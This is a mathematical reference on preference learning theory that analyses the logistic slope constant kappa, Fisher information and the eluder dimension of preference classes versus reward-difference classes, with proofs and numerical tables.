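Much of this theory comes from logistic bandits, where the learner picks one action per round and gets a yes or no whose probability is a logistic function of a linear score. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) defines $\kappa$ as the largest value of $1/\sigma'$, as we do here. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) use the same definition for comparisons.

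But *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2017) uses $\kappa$ for the smallest slope itself, taken over parameters within distance 1 of the true one. This is essentially the reciprocal of the definition used by Faury and colleagues, who say in a footnote that it "slightly differs" from theirs. So $1/\kappa$ in the 2017 paper corresponds to $\kappa$ here. Wang and colleagues write $\alpha$ for a lower bound on the slope, as this report does.

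The constant $\kappa_*$ is the reciprocal of the slope at the best action only. Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Recommend*, distinguish it from $\kappa$. The two can be very different. If the best action has score 0 and the worst has score −10, then $\kappa_* = 4$ and $\kappa$ is about 22,000. The distinction helps in reading *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2020), where the best-case regret rate improves as "$\kappa$" grows. Liu and colleagues restate that rate with $\kappa_*$.

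### Slope, curvature and information

Suppose a learner estimates the reward difference $z$ of one pair by minimizing the logistic loss, which is $-\log\sigma(z)$ if the person prefers the first option and $-\log(1-\sigma(z))$ if they prefer the second. Let $y$ be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The first derivative of the loss is then $\sigma(z)-y$, and the second is $\sigma'(z)$, which doesn't depend on $y$. Where the link is flat, the loss has almost no curvature, so quite different values of $z$ fit the answers about equally well. This is why Liu and colleagues call the slope "local curvature". The term describes the curvature of the loss, since the link's own second derivative is zero at $z=0$, where $\sigma'$ is largest.

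The slope also equals the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. After $n$ answers, the best achievable standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n \times \text{information}}$. The information in one answer is the variance of the first derivative above, which is just the variance of the bit:

$$I(z) = p(1-p) = \sigma'(z), \qquad p = \sigma(z).$$

For other links, the information is $\sigma'(z)^2/(p(1-p))$, which generally differs from the slope.

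Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this quantity to choose which pairs of responses people should label. For linear rewards, the information about the parameters is the sum over comparisons of $p(1-p)\,vv^\top$, where $v$ is the difference between the two feature vectors. A good comparison therefore has a large $v$ and an uncertain outcome. Their example is a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

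These two aims conflict, because options with very different features often have very different rewards. With a single feature and parameter $\theta$, a comparison with feature difference $s$ gives information $s^2\sigma'(\theta s)$ about $\theta$. This information is largest when the reward difference $\theta s$ is about 2.4, where the person prefers the better option 92% of the time. Smaller differences give less information because the features are too similar, and larger ones do because the answer is too predictable.

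### Exponential growth

The logistic slope is

$$\sigma'(z) = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1+e^{-z})^2} = \frac{1}{(e^{z/2}+e^{-z/2})^2} = \frac{1}{4\cosh^2(z/2)}.$$

The sigmoid's slope falls as $|z|$ grows, so its minimum over the reward range is at $z=B$. The constant $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of that minimum, $\kappa = 4\cosh^2(B/2) = 2 + e^B + e^{-B}$, which lies between $e^B$ and $4e^B$.

| Reward range $B$ | Preference probability at $B$ | Smallest slope $\alpha$ | $\kappa$ | $\rho$ |
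|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.00665 | 150 | 37.6 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0000454 | 22,028 | 5,507 |

Since $\kappa = 1/(p(1-p))$ for the most one-sided comparison, it's roughly one over the probability that a person picks the worse response. Faury and colleagues make the same calculation for online advertising, where a click probability of 1 in 1,000 gives a $\kappa$ of about 1,000. If a person picks the worse of two responses once in 1,000 comparisons, $\kappa$ is again about 1,000, and the reward difference is 6.9. So $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the reward range, but only in inverse proportion to how often the person picks the worse response.

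Such one-sided preferences are common when a question has a single correct answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that in practice one response can strictly dominate another, which implies a very large reward range under Bradley–Terry. If people never prefer the wrong answer, the model cannot represent their preferences exactly with any finite reward range.

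The constant $\kappa$ is easy to overlook when the reward range is small and fixed. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* restricts rewards to $[0, 1]$, so $\kappa$ is at most 5.1 and can be absorbed into the constants. The proof in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* has a factor of $4e$ in its confidence radius, but a result for general ranges would instead need a factor that grows with $B$.

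Doubling $B$ roughly squares $\kappa$, so a factor of 2 in the range matters a lot. The 2025 paper on exp(R_max) takes rewards between $-R_{\max}/2$ and $R_{\max}/2$, which gives $B = R_{\max}$. Rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ would give $B = 2R_{\max}$, which for $R_{\max}=5$ raises $\kappa$ from 150 to 22,028. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2023) defines $\kappa$ over feature vectors no longer than a single trajectory's can be. The difference between two trajectories' feature vectors can be twice as long, so the definition, read literally, covers only half the possible range.

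### Long trajectories and decisive people

In sequential problems, the reward range grows with the number of steps. If each step has a reward between 0 and 1, a trajectory of $H$ steps has a total reward between 0 and $H$, so two trajectories can differ by up to $B = H$. With ten steps, $\kappa$ can reach 22,028, and with twenty steps, about 485 million. Two trajectories differ by the full $H$ only if one earns the maximum reward at every step and the other earns nothing.

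This dependence on $H$ can be hard to see in a theorem. The regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues for known transitions doesn't contain $H$ explicitly, but they explain that it depends on the horizon through the bound on the length of the trajectory features, which can grow in proportion to $H$. Their $\kappa$ depends exponentially on that length.

The learner can't avoid this problem by using smaller rewards. Suppose the person prefers the first option with probability $\sigma(\eta z)$, where a larger $\eta$ (the inverse of a temperature) means more decisive answers. Wang and colleagues note that the smallest slope is then of order $\eta e^{-\eta H}$. For $H=10$, changing $\eta$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces $\kappa$ from 22,028 to 51. But $\eta$ describes the person, and the learner can choose only the units of reward. Dividing every reward by 10 reduces the range from 10 to 1, but it also reduces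 a gap of 0.1 that the learner had to detect to 0.01, and detecting it takes exactly as many comparisons as before.

A person who really is less decisive does provide different information. One answer carries information $\eta^2\sigma'(\eta z)$ about $z$. At a reward difference of 10, this is 0.000045 for $\eta = 1$ and 0.0044 for $\eta = 0.24$, so the less decisive person is nearly 100 times as informative. For two options of almost equal reward, the person with $\eta = 1$ is about 17 times as informative. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, interpret this constant as the judge's "expertise", and their guarantee improves as the slope at zero increases. This fits their algorithm, which compares a policy with a slightly perturbed version of itself and so depends on how well the person judges small differences.

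### The probit link

The exponential rate also depends on the choice of link. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, an alternative to Bradley–Terry (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*), replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution (the probit link). Its slope is the normal density, which falls like $e^{-B^2/2}$, while the logistic slope falls like $e^{-B}$.

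For a fair comparison, we can stretch the normal curve horizontally until its slope at zero is also 1/4. Its $\kappa$ is then 4.9 at $B=1$, 542 at $B=5$ and about 1.3 billion at $B=10$. The information in an answer falls almost as fast as the slope, although at $B=10$ it is about four times the slope. Yet the two curves never differ by more than two percentage points in probability, so it would take a lot of data to tell which one describes a person better. At large ranges, then, $\kappa$ depends mostly on an assumption about very one-sided comparisons, where data are least able to check it.

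### Why theorems assume a positive, known slope

Wang and colleagues assume that the learner knows the link and that its slope is at least some $\alpha > 0$ over the whole reward range. They justify this with two examples in which the learner can't identify the best policy even if it knows every preference probability exactly.

Both examples have three final states, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. Action $b$ always leads to $s_2$, while action $a$ leads at random to $s_1$ or $s_3$. In the first example (their Lemma 3), the two outcomes of $a$ are equally likely. The link is a hard threshold, so the person always prefers the option with the higher reward, which means $s_1$ over $s_2$ and $s_2$ over $s_3$. Choosing between $a$ and $b$ requires knowing whether the reward gap between $s_1$ and $s_2$ is larger than the gap between $s_2$ and $s_3$, but the person's answers reveal only the order of the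 rewards.

In the second example (Lemma 2), the learner doesn't know which of two links is correct. One is logistic, and the other has slope 1 up to a reward difference of 0.3 and slope 0.516 beyond it. The paper's formula works only for positive differences, but we can extend it to negative ones by symmetry. The person prefers $s_1$ to $s_2$ with probability 0.7, $s_2$ to $s_3$ with probability 0.8, and $s_1$ to $s_3$ with probability 0.903. Both links can produce all three probabilities, each with a different set of rewards.

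In the paper, $a$ leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.39 and to $s_3$ with probability 0.61, but with these numbers $b$ is better under both links. Swapping the two probabilities, as in the last two rows of the table, makes the example work.

| Link | Rewards of $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ | Expected reward of $a$ | Expected reward of $b$ | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.5, 0, −1 | −0.25 | 0 | $b$ |
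| Threshold | 1, 0, −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | $a$ |
| Logistic | 0.847, 0, −1.386 | −0.024 | 0 | $b$ |
| Two-slope | 0.2, 0, −0.3 | 0.005 | 0 | $a$ |

Any probability of reaching $s_1$ between about 0.600 and 0.621 would also work. The range is narrow because the two links give nearly the same ratio of the two reward gaps.

The first example uses a threshold link, which has $\alpha = 0$ and infinite $\kappa$. The second has a different cause, since both of its links have slopes well above zero over the differences that occur. A small $\kappa$ therefore doesn't help if the link is unknown. Both examples need an action with a random outcome. If every action led to one known state, knowing the order of the states would be enough, and a threshold link would reveal that order without noise.

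Zhang and Ying get around the second problem by asking a person to compare the average reward of two batches of trajectories, one from each policy. A majority vote over many such comparisons estimates which policy has the higher expected reward. The link must be increasing, symmetric and smooth, with a positive slope at zero, but the learner doesn't need to know its formula. The algorithm is only guaranteed to approach a stationary policy, one that small changes don't noticeably improve, and Zhang and Ying concede that people may struggle to judge the average of a large batch.

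### The number of comparisons

Suppose two candidates put the reward difference of a pair at $B$ and at $B - \Delta$, with $\Delta$ small. Their preference probabilities differ by about $\Delta/\kappa$. Each answer has variance of about $1/\kappa$, so the average of $n$ answers has standard error $1/\sqrt{\kappa n}$. This falls to the size of the gap when

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa n}} \approx \frac{\Delta}{\kappa}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad n \approx \frac{\kappa}{\Delta^2}.$$

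Liu and colleagues use the same scaling in their lower bound for logistic bandits. They bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two answer distributions, which measures how much evidence one answer provides, by a constant times $\Delta^2/\kappa_*$. All the actions in their construction have nearly the same slope, so $\kappa_*$ applies to every observation.

If the person instead gave a numeric rating of the reward difference with noise of variance 1, the standard error would be $1/\sqrt{n}$, and about $1/\Delta^2$ ratings would reduce it to $\Delta$, or 100 ratings for $\Delta = 0.1$. The same precision takes about 400 comparisons when the two rewards are almost equal, 15,000 at $B=5$ and 2.2 million at $B=10$. A reliable decision takes several times more data with either kind of feedback, and noisier ratings would narrow the gap between the number of ratings and the number of comparisons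 needed.

Some proofs require even more comparisons. To estimate a reward difference to within $\Delta$, Wang and colleagues ask about the same pair on the order of $1/(\alpha^2\Delta^2) = \kappa^2/\Delta^2$ times. The extra factor of $\kappa$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest variance a binary answer can have, 1/4, even when the person almost always gives the same answer. At $B=5$ and $\Delta=0.1$, this raises the count from about 15,000 to about 2.3 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The sample complexity in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* also contains $\kappa^2$. A Bernstein inequality uses the actual variance, which removes the extra factor for a single pair. Faury and colleagues proved an inequality of this type for learners that choose each query based on earlier answers.

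## From reward differences to probabilities

Estimating one large reward difference from a person's answers takes about $\kappa$ times as many observations as estimating it from numeric ratings. The eluder dimension concerns whole sequences of pairs, some of which may lie where the link is flat and others where it is steep. The link's effect on the dimension therefore depends on how unevenly it shrinks gaps, which the slope ratio $\rho$ measures. The link can raise or lower the dimension by a factor of at most about $\rho^2$, provided we measure the two classes at matching resolutions.

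### Statement

Suppose all reward differences in $\mathcal{D}$ lie between $-B$ and $B$, and the link's slope on that interval lies between $\alpha > 0$ and $C$, so that $\rho = C/\alpha$. Write $\lceil \rho^2 \rceil$ for $\rho^2$ rounded up to a whole number. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\dim_E(\mathcal{P}, \varepsilon) \;\le\; \lceil \rho^2 \rceil \, \dim_E(\mathcal{D}, \varepsilon/C),$$

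$$\dim_E(\mathcal{D}, \varepsilon) \;\le\; \lceil \rho^2 \rceil \, \dim_E(\mathcal{P}, \alpha\varepsilon).$$

These two inequalities were derived for this reference using existing arguments. Russo and Van Roy proved a bound of the same form for a linear score passed through a link function, and Li and colleagues restated it with a slight improvement. The proof below combines the slope argument from that result with the sorting argument Russo and Van Roy used to count rounds with large width, and it doesn't require the rewards to be linear.

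### Proof

**From probabilities to rewards.** Let $f$ and $g$ be two functions in $\mathcal{D}$ and let $z$ be a pair of options. By the mean value theorem, there is a number $\xi$ between $f(z)$ and $g(z)$ with

$$\sigma(f(z)) - \sigma(g(z)) = \sigma'(\xi)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big).$$

So the probability gap has the same sign as the reward gap and is between $\alpha$ and $C$ times as large.

Now take a sequence of pairs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ that is valid for $\mathcal{P}$ at some scale $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$. For each $k$, there are $f$ and $g$ in $\mathcal{D}$ whose probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon'$ in root summed squares on the earlier pairs, and by more than $\varepsilon'$ at $z_k$. Translating both facts into rewards gives

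$$\sqrt{\sum_{i<k} \big(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\big)^2} \le \frac{\varepsilon'}{\alpha}, \qquad f(z_k) - g(z_k) > \frac{\varepsilon'}{C}.$$

Let $\eta = \varepsilon'/C$, so that $\varepsilon'/\alpha = \rho\eta$. The reward gap at the new pair is above $\eta$, as required for a sequence for $\mathcal{D}$ at scale $\eta$. But the earlier gaps may add up to $\rho\eta$, and in such a sequence they can add up to at most $\eta$.

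Suppose that, in $\mathcal{D}$, the pair $z_k$ is $\eta$-dependent on a group of earlier pairs. Then the square root of the summed squared differences between $f$ and $g$ on that group must exceed $\eta$, since otherwise $f$ and $g$ could differ by at most $\eta$ at $z_k$. If $z_k$ depends on $K \ge 1$ disjoint groups, the squared differences over these groups sum to more than $K\eta^2$. The total is at most $\rho^2\eta^2$, so $K < \rho^2$.

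**Sorting.** Let $m = \lceil \rho^2 \rceil$. We start with $m$ empty groups and go through the sequence in order, adding each pair to a group of which it is $\eta$-independent. An empty group always qualifies, because $f$ and $g$ differ by more than $\eta$ at the new pair. If no group qualified, the new pair would be $\eta$-dependent on $m$ disjoint groups, which contradicts the limit just proved because $m \ge \rho^2$. So every pair goes into some group.

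Within a group, each pair is $\eta$-independent of the ones before it, so the group has at most $\dim_E(\mathcal{D}, \eta)$ members. Any sequence longer than $m \dim_E(\mathcal{D}, \eta)$ would therefore have to contain a pair that depends on all $m$ groups, so $n \le m \dim_E(\mathcal{D}, \eta)$. The first inequality follows because $\eta \ge \varepsilon/C$ and the dimension can't increase at a coarser resolution.

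In the reverse direction, if a sequence is valid for $\mathcal{D}$ at scale $\varepsilon'$, the probabilities differ by at most $C\varepsilon'$ on the earlier pairs and by more than $\alpha\varepsilon'$ at the new one. With $\eta = \alpha\varepsilon'$, the bound on the earlier pairs is again $\rho\eta$, and the rest of the proof is the same with $\mathcal{P}$ in place of $\mathcal{D}$. Alternatively, the first argument can be applied to the inverse link, which maps probabilities back to reward differences. Its slopes lie between $1/C$ and $1/\alpha$, so their ratio is also $\rho$.

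For a straight-line link, $\rho = 1$ and the two inequalities together give $\dim_E(\mathcal{P}, C\varepsilon) = \dim_E(\mathcal{D}, \varepsilon)$. For the logistic link with $B = 1$, $\rho^2$ is 1.62, so any eluder sequence of comparison probabilities splits into at most two eluder sequences of reward differences.

### What the proof needs

The slope has to stay between $\alpha$ and $C$ for every candidate, not only for the true reward function. Ben Yahmed and colleagues define $\kappa$ from the true function's reward differences alone, so $\kappa$ can be much smaller than $1/\alpha$ if some candidates have a wider range than the true function. It can't replace $1/\alpha$ here, because $\xi$ may lie anywhere between the values of two candidates. Wang and colleagues bound the slope over the whole interval from $-H$ to $H$, which is enough.

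The link's shape doesn't matter outside the reward range. The logistic link can therefore still be used, even though its slope has no positive lower bound on the whole line. Li and colleagues note in a footnote that replacing the link with a straight line beyond the range leaves the class unchanged.

The proof also works for the other definitions of the dimension in this literature. Wang et al. and Chen et al. use $\ge$ instead of a strict inequality at the new point, which changes none of the steps. If one of the two functions is always the true function, the same argument bounds the fixed-truth dimension of $\mathcal{P}$ by that of $\mathcal{D}$.

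Since the slope argument treats each pair separately, the link can vary between pairs. For example, experts might judge some pairs and the public others, with a known link for each group. We then take $\alpha$ and $C$ over all the links. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* uses a definition for vector-valued functions that replaces the gap with the length of the difference vector. The inequalities also hold for this definition if the link acts on each coordinate, as when a person says separately which response is more accurate and which is more polite.

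### Why the ratio appears squared

Suppose two candidates predict reward differences of 5 and 4.9 on most pairs, and 0.05 and −0.05 on one last pair. In reward units, the gap between them is 0.1 on every pair, so at a resolution just below 0.1 the last pair depends on any single earlier pair.

Suppose two candidate reward functions give reward differences of 5 and 4.9 on every earlier pair, and 0.05 and −0.05 on the last pair. The logistic link turns these into probabilities that are 0.0007 apart on each earlier pair and 0.025 apart on the last, a gap about 36 times as large. Because the definition adds squared gaps, it takes about $36^2 \approx 1{,}300$ earlier pairs to match the last one. With fewer, the two candidates can still nearly agree on the earlier pairs and differ clearly on the last.

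This doesn't yet give a long eluder sequence. For each flat pair in the sequence, two other candidates would have to differ strongly on that pair while agreeing on all the earlier ones. The inequality allows a class to contain such candidates at every step, but it doesn't settle whether real classes do. Li and colleagues described that question as open, to the best of their knowledge, for linear scores.

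If we add absolute differences instead of squares, the same proof gives the multiplier $\lceil \rho \rceil$. The earlier gaps then sum to at most $\rho\eta$ and each group contributes more than $\eta$, so a pair depends on fewer than $\rho$ groups. For the logistic link at $B = 5$, the multiplier is 38 instead of 1,415. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eluder dimension* that the usual dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ equals the absolute-value version at scale $\varepsilon^2$, applied to squared differences. Squaring the differences also squares the slope bounds $\alpha$ and $C$, so their ratio becomes $\rho^2$ instead of $\rho$.

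A least-squares fit limits the sum of squared past disagreements, so a proof that uses absolute differences to get the smaller multiplier needs another way to control those differences.

If candidates had to agree exactly on earlier pairs, the link would have no effect, because a strictly increasing link gives equal probabilities if and only if the reward differences are equal. The factor $\rho^2$ arises only because small disagreements are allowed.

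### Matching the resolutions

The first inequality converts a resolution of $\varepsilon$ in probability to $\varepsilon/C$ in reward. For the logistic link, $C = 1/4$, so a probability gap of one percentage point requires a reward gap of at least 0.04.

The second inequality has to hold even for pairs where a reward gap produces the smallest probability gap. At $B = 5$, a reward gap of 0.1 may produce a probability gap of only 0.0007, and at $B = 10$, only 0.0000048. A coarser resolution can miss such gaps, so the link can also make the dimension smaller.

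Using the same number for both resolutions can give misleading dimensions. For example, the earlier class with one special point can be defined on a continuum of options with rewards 0 and 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\mathcal{D}$ then has infinite dimension, but $\mathcal{P}$ has dimension 0 because the preference probabilities all lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so no two candidates' probabilities differ by 0.5. The problem is no easier, since $\mathcal{P}$ also has infinite dimension at the matching probability resolution, about 0.098.

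For linear classes, the change of resolution only affects a logarithm, but for richer classes its effect can be large. Applying one inequality and then the other brings us back to the original class with a resolution $\rho$ times finer. If the dimension grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^5$, this change alone multiplies it by about 75 million at $B = 5$. The two inequalities can therefore leave a wide interval for the dimension of $\mathcal{P}$.

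### Linear rewards

With linear rewards, $\mathcal{P}$ is a generalized linear class, meaning a linear function followed by a link. Suppose the feature differences have length at most 1 and the parameters have length at most $S$. The bound that Russo and Van Roy prove in an appendix is then

$$\dim_E(\mathcal{P}, \varepsilon) \le 3d\rho^2\,\frac{e}{e-1}\,\ln\!\left(3\rho^2 + 3\rho^2\Big(\frac{2SC}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\right) + 1.$$

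This is of order $d\rho^2\log(\rho SC/\varepsilon)$. Their main text gives the logarithm as $\log(r\varepsilon)$, where $r$ is their name for $\rho$. That must be a slip, since it would make the dimension smaller at finer resolutions.

The proof follows the determinant argument for linear classes. With a link, a point can be surprising even if it adds much less to $V$, so each surprising point is only guaranteed to multiply the determinant by at least $1 + 1/(2\rho^2)$, compared with 3/2 in the linear case. At $B = 5$, this is an increase of 0.035% instead of 50%. At this minimum rate, it takes about $\rho^2$ times as many points to reach the polynomial limit on the determinant. One step of the printed proof still has 3/2, left over from the linear case, but the last step uses the right factor.

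The transfer inequality gives nearly the same result without a new determinant calculation. Inserting Russo and Van Roy's linear bound for $\mathcal{D}$ yields

$$\dim_E(\mathcal{P}, \varepsilon) \le \lceil \rho^2 \rceil \left[3d\,\frac{e}{e-1}\,\ln\!\left(3 + 3\Big(\frac{2SC}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\right) + 1\right].$$

Here $\rho$ no longer appears inside the logarithm. The restated bound of Li and colleagues has the same form, with a multiplier of order $\rho^2$ and only the largest slope inside the logarithm.

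This example uses $d = 10$ features, a logistic link and a probability resolution of 0.01. Feature differences have length at most 1, so setting $S = B$ gives the reward range $B$.

| Reward range $B$ | Multiplier $\lceil\rho^2\rceil$ | Bound for $\mathcal{D}$ at 0.04 | Bound for $\mathcal{P}$ by transfer | Bound for $\mathcal{P}$ from Russo and Van Roy's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 424 | 848 | 722 |
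| 5 | 1,415 | 577 | 816,000 | 1.3 million |
| 10 | 30 million | 643 | 20 billion | 44 billion |

Increasing the range $B$ from 1 to 10 raises the bound for reward differences by about half. The multiplier grows by a factor of 15 million, because $\rho$ is roughly $e^B/4$ and so $\rho^2$ is roughly $e^{2B}/16$. At $B = 1$, Russo and Van Roy's formula gives the smaller bound because it doesn't round $\rho^2$ up to 2. At the larger ranges, the transfer bound is smaller by a factor of about two, a minor difference compared with the size of the multiplier.

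A bound of 816,000 is useless for a project that can collect only tens of thousands of human comparisons. It can also be very loose. Reversing a pair only changes the sign of the reward gap, so 100 options give only 4,950 distinct pairs, and the dimension of $\mathcal{P}$ can't exceed that number at any reward range. The multiplier therefore matters mostly when the set of options is very large or infinite, as with possible responses to a prompt.

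Chen and colleagues restate the generalized linear bound for preferences, with order $d\rho^2\log(\rho LSC/\varepsilon)$. Here $L$ is the largest length of a feature vector for a pair of trajectories, so the bound also covers features that aren't scaled to length 1. Their main theorem assumes a number $d_{\mathbb{T}}$ that bounds the dimension of $\mathcal{P}$. They correctly note that this includes logistic preferences as a special case, but their bound on $d_{\mathbb{T}}$ in this case contains $\rho^2$. At $B = 5$, a reader who takes $d_{\mathbb{T}}$ to be roughly the number of features would underestimate this bound by a factor of more than 1,000.

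### Rewards that are not linear

The generalized linear bound helps little when a class requires a huge number of features. Suppose each option is a string of $d$ entries, each $1$ or $-1$, and the reward is the product of the entries at an unknown set of positions. Li and colleagues show that this class, the parities, has eluder dimension at most $d$. But writing it as a linear function followed by any increasing link takes at least $2^{d/2} - 1$ features.

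Suppose the learner compares each string with the string of all ones, which has reward 1 under every candidate. The reward differences are then the original rewards minus 1, so their eluder dimension is still at most $d$. The range is 2, which gives $\rho^2 = 5.7$, so by the transfer inequality the preference class for these comparisons has dimension at most $6d$. For $d = 40$ this bound is 240, whereas the generalized linear bound would have to use more than a million features.

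Even the factor of 6 is unnecessary here, because the anchored differences take only the values 0 and −2. A straight line passes through the two corresponding points of the link, so the probabilities are an affine function of the differences and the dimension stays at most 40. A curved link can increase the dimension only if the candidates' reward differences fall on several parts of the curve.

### Infinite and exponential dimensions

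For a fixed finite reward range, $\rho$ is finite, and the two inequalities imply that $\mathcal{D}$ has finite dimension at every resolution exactly when $\mathcal{P}$ does. The link therefore can't make an unlearnable class of reward differences learnable by this measure. It also can't reverse the increase in dimension caused by subtraction. In the $r_j$ example, subtraction raised the dimension from 3 to at least $N - 2$. The relevant comparisons have reward differences of −1, 0 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.27, 0.5 and 0.73, so the same $N - 2$ pairs remain a valid sequence at any probability resolution below 0.23.

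The eluder dimension's exponential growth with the number of input dimensions carries over in the same way. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues consider rewards of the form $\mathrm{relu}(\theta \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ has $d$ coordinates and length at most 1, and the vector $(\theta, b)$ has length at most $R$. They prove a lower bound of $(R/4\varepsilon)^{d/2}$ on the eluder dimension.

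Their construction places many unit vectors $u$ on the sphere so that no two have an inner product above $1 - \varepsilon$. For $R = 2$, the candidate reward for each $u$ is $\mathrm{relu}(u \cdot x - (1-\varepsilon))$, which is 0 except on a small cap around $u$, where it rises to $\varepsilon$. The learner again has to search for one special point, and the number of caps that fit on the sphere grows exponentially with $d$. The sphere's surface has only $d - 1$ dimensions, so this packing argument really supports an exponent of $(d-1)/2$. A standard estimate of a cap's area shows that at least $2(1/2\varepsilon)^{(d-1)/2}$ caps fit. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is at least 200,000 caps when $d = 11$ and 20 billion when $d = 21$.

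The difference class inherits this growth because all these candidates have reward 0 at the origin, so comparing $u$ with the origin gives a reward difference equal to the reward of $u$. The reward range of the whole class is at most $\sqrt{2}R$, or 2.83, and the corresponding multiplier is 23 for every $d$. For $d = 11$, the second inequality then implies that $\mathcal{P}$ has eluder dimension at least 8,696 at a probability resolution just below 0.0026.

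A direct calculation gives a better result than the inequality. All the candidates in the construction have rewards between 0 and 0.05, so the comparisons are near ties, where the link is steepest. Each special point changes a preference probability from 0.5 to about 0.5125, and all 200,000 pairs form a valid sequence at a resolution just below 0.0125. The inequality loses a factor of 23 because it also covers flat parts of the link, where none of this construction's comparisons fall.

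Both conditions matter. If the reward range grew with $d$, the multiplier would also grow exponentially, and the second inequality might no longer guarantee exponential growth for $\mathcal{P}$. If the growth came from something that subtraction removes, such as an unknown score for each prompt, $\mathcal{D}$ wouldn't have that growth.

When the slope is zero, either the reward class or the preference class can have finite dimension while the other's is infinite. Suppose rewards are linear in two or more dimensions and a person always prefers the option with the higher reward. $\mathcal{D}$ has dimension of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but the preference class consists of linear classifiers, and Li and colleagues note that their dimension is infinite. We can keep choosing feature differences closer and closer to the boundary between the two answers, because rotating the boundary slightly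 changes the newest answer without changing any earlier one.

The dimension of $\mathcal{P}$ can also be smaller than that of $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose the options are numbers between 0 and 1, and the candidates are all bounded, strictly increasing reward functions. The dimension of $\mathcal{D}$ is infinite at small resolutions, because the reward may jump almost anywhere. But a person who always picks the option with the higher reward always picks the larger number, so every candidate predicts the same answers and the dimension of $\mathcal{P}$ is 0.

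## Whether the exponential growth of the dimension is real

The factor $\rho^2$ in the transfer inequality is only an upper bound. For linear rewards, Li and colleagues give a matching lower bound for the remaining part, of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which leaves open whether $\rho^2$ could be smaller. With many features, the link can make the dimension grow exponentially with the reward range, but with few features the growth is only polynomial. Derivations below without a named source are this reference's own.

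### A long sequence in many dimensions

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in $d$ dimensions grows exponentially with $d$. Bakhtiari and colleagues use a packing lemma that guarantees, for any $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, at least $\lfloor e^{d\zeta^2/8} \rfloor$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions whose pairwise inner products are at most $\zeta$ in absolute value.

Take $N$ such vectors $u_1, \dots, u_N$ with $\zeta = 1/4$ as the items, and add an anchor. The candidates are

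$$r_j(x) = b\,(u_j \cdot x) \ \text{ for items } x, \qquad r_j(\text{anchor}) = b/2 .$$

Under $r_j$, item $u_j$ has reward $b$ and every other item has a reward between $-b/4$ and $b/4$. So the reward of $u_j$ is $b/2$ above the anchor's, and the reward of every other item is at least $b/4$ below the anchor's. The person prefers $u_j$ to the anchor with probability $\sigma(b/2)$, and prefers any other item to the anchor with probability at most $e^{-b/4}$.

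Now compare the items with the anchor in order, for $b \ge 8$. At $u_k$, the candidates $r_k$ and $r_N$ give probabilities at least 0.84 apart. On each earlier item, both probabilities are at most $e^{-b/4}$, so their squared difference is at most $e^{-b/2}$. The sum over the $k-1$ earlier items stays below $1/4$ as long as $k - 1 \le e^{b/2}/4$. Therefore

$$\dim_E(\mathcal{P}, 1/2) \;\ge\; \min\!\left(N, \tfrac14 e^{b/2}\right) - 1 .$$

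The dimension of the difference class does not grow this way. It is of order $d \log b$, because the class is linear in $d+1$ features. The anchor adds the extra feature, like the free constant in the lemma of Wang and colleagues. In reward units, $r_k$ and $r_N$ usually disagree noticeably on earlier items, and these disagreements soon add up. The link shrinks them because both candidates give the anchor a win probability close to 1.

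For $b = 20$, the sequence can have about 5,500 members. The packing lemma guarantees enough vectors only when $d \ge 1{,}103$, where the upper bound for $\mathcal{D}$ is about 44,000, so these numbers don't yet show a gap between the two classes. An error-correcting code gives a better packing. The extended BCH code of length 64 has $2^{16}$ codewords, any two of which differ in at least 24 places, and it contains the complement of every codeword. Keeping one codeword from each complementary pair and replacing its zeros and ones by $\pm 1/8$ gives 32,768 unit vectors in 64 dimensions, with pairwise inner products of at most 1/4 in absolute value. The length-256 code in the same family is large enough for $b = 40$.

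| $b$ | Dimensions of the vectors | $\mathcal{D}$ at resolution 2 | $\mathcal{P}$ at resolution 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64 | at most 2,600 | at least 5,500 |
| 40 | 256 | at most 12,000 | at least 121 million |

The two resolutions match, because the logistic link's steepest slope is 1/4.

### How much of ρ² is necessary

With inner products of 1/4, the anchored comparisons have reward range $B = 3b/4$. The lower bound then grows like $e^{2B/3}$, while $\rho^2$ grows like $e^{2B}$. Smaller inner products remove most of this difference. If they are at most $1/b$, every ordinary item loses to the anchor by at least $b/2 - 1$, so the sequence can have about $e^{b-2}/4$ members. The range is now $B = b/2 + 1$, and in terms of $B$ the length is

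$$\tfrac14 e^{2B-4} \;\approx\; 0.07\,\rho^2 .$$

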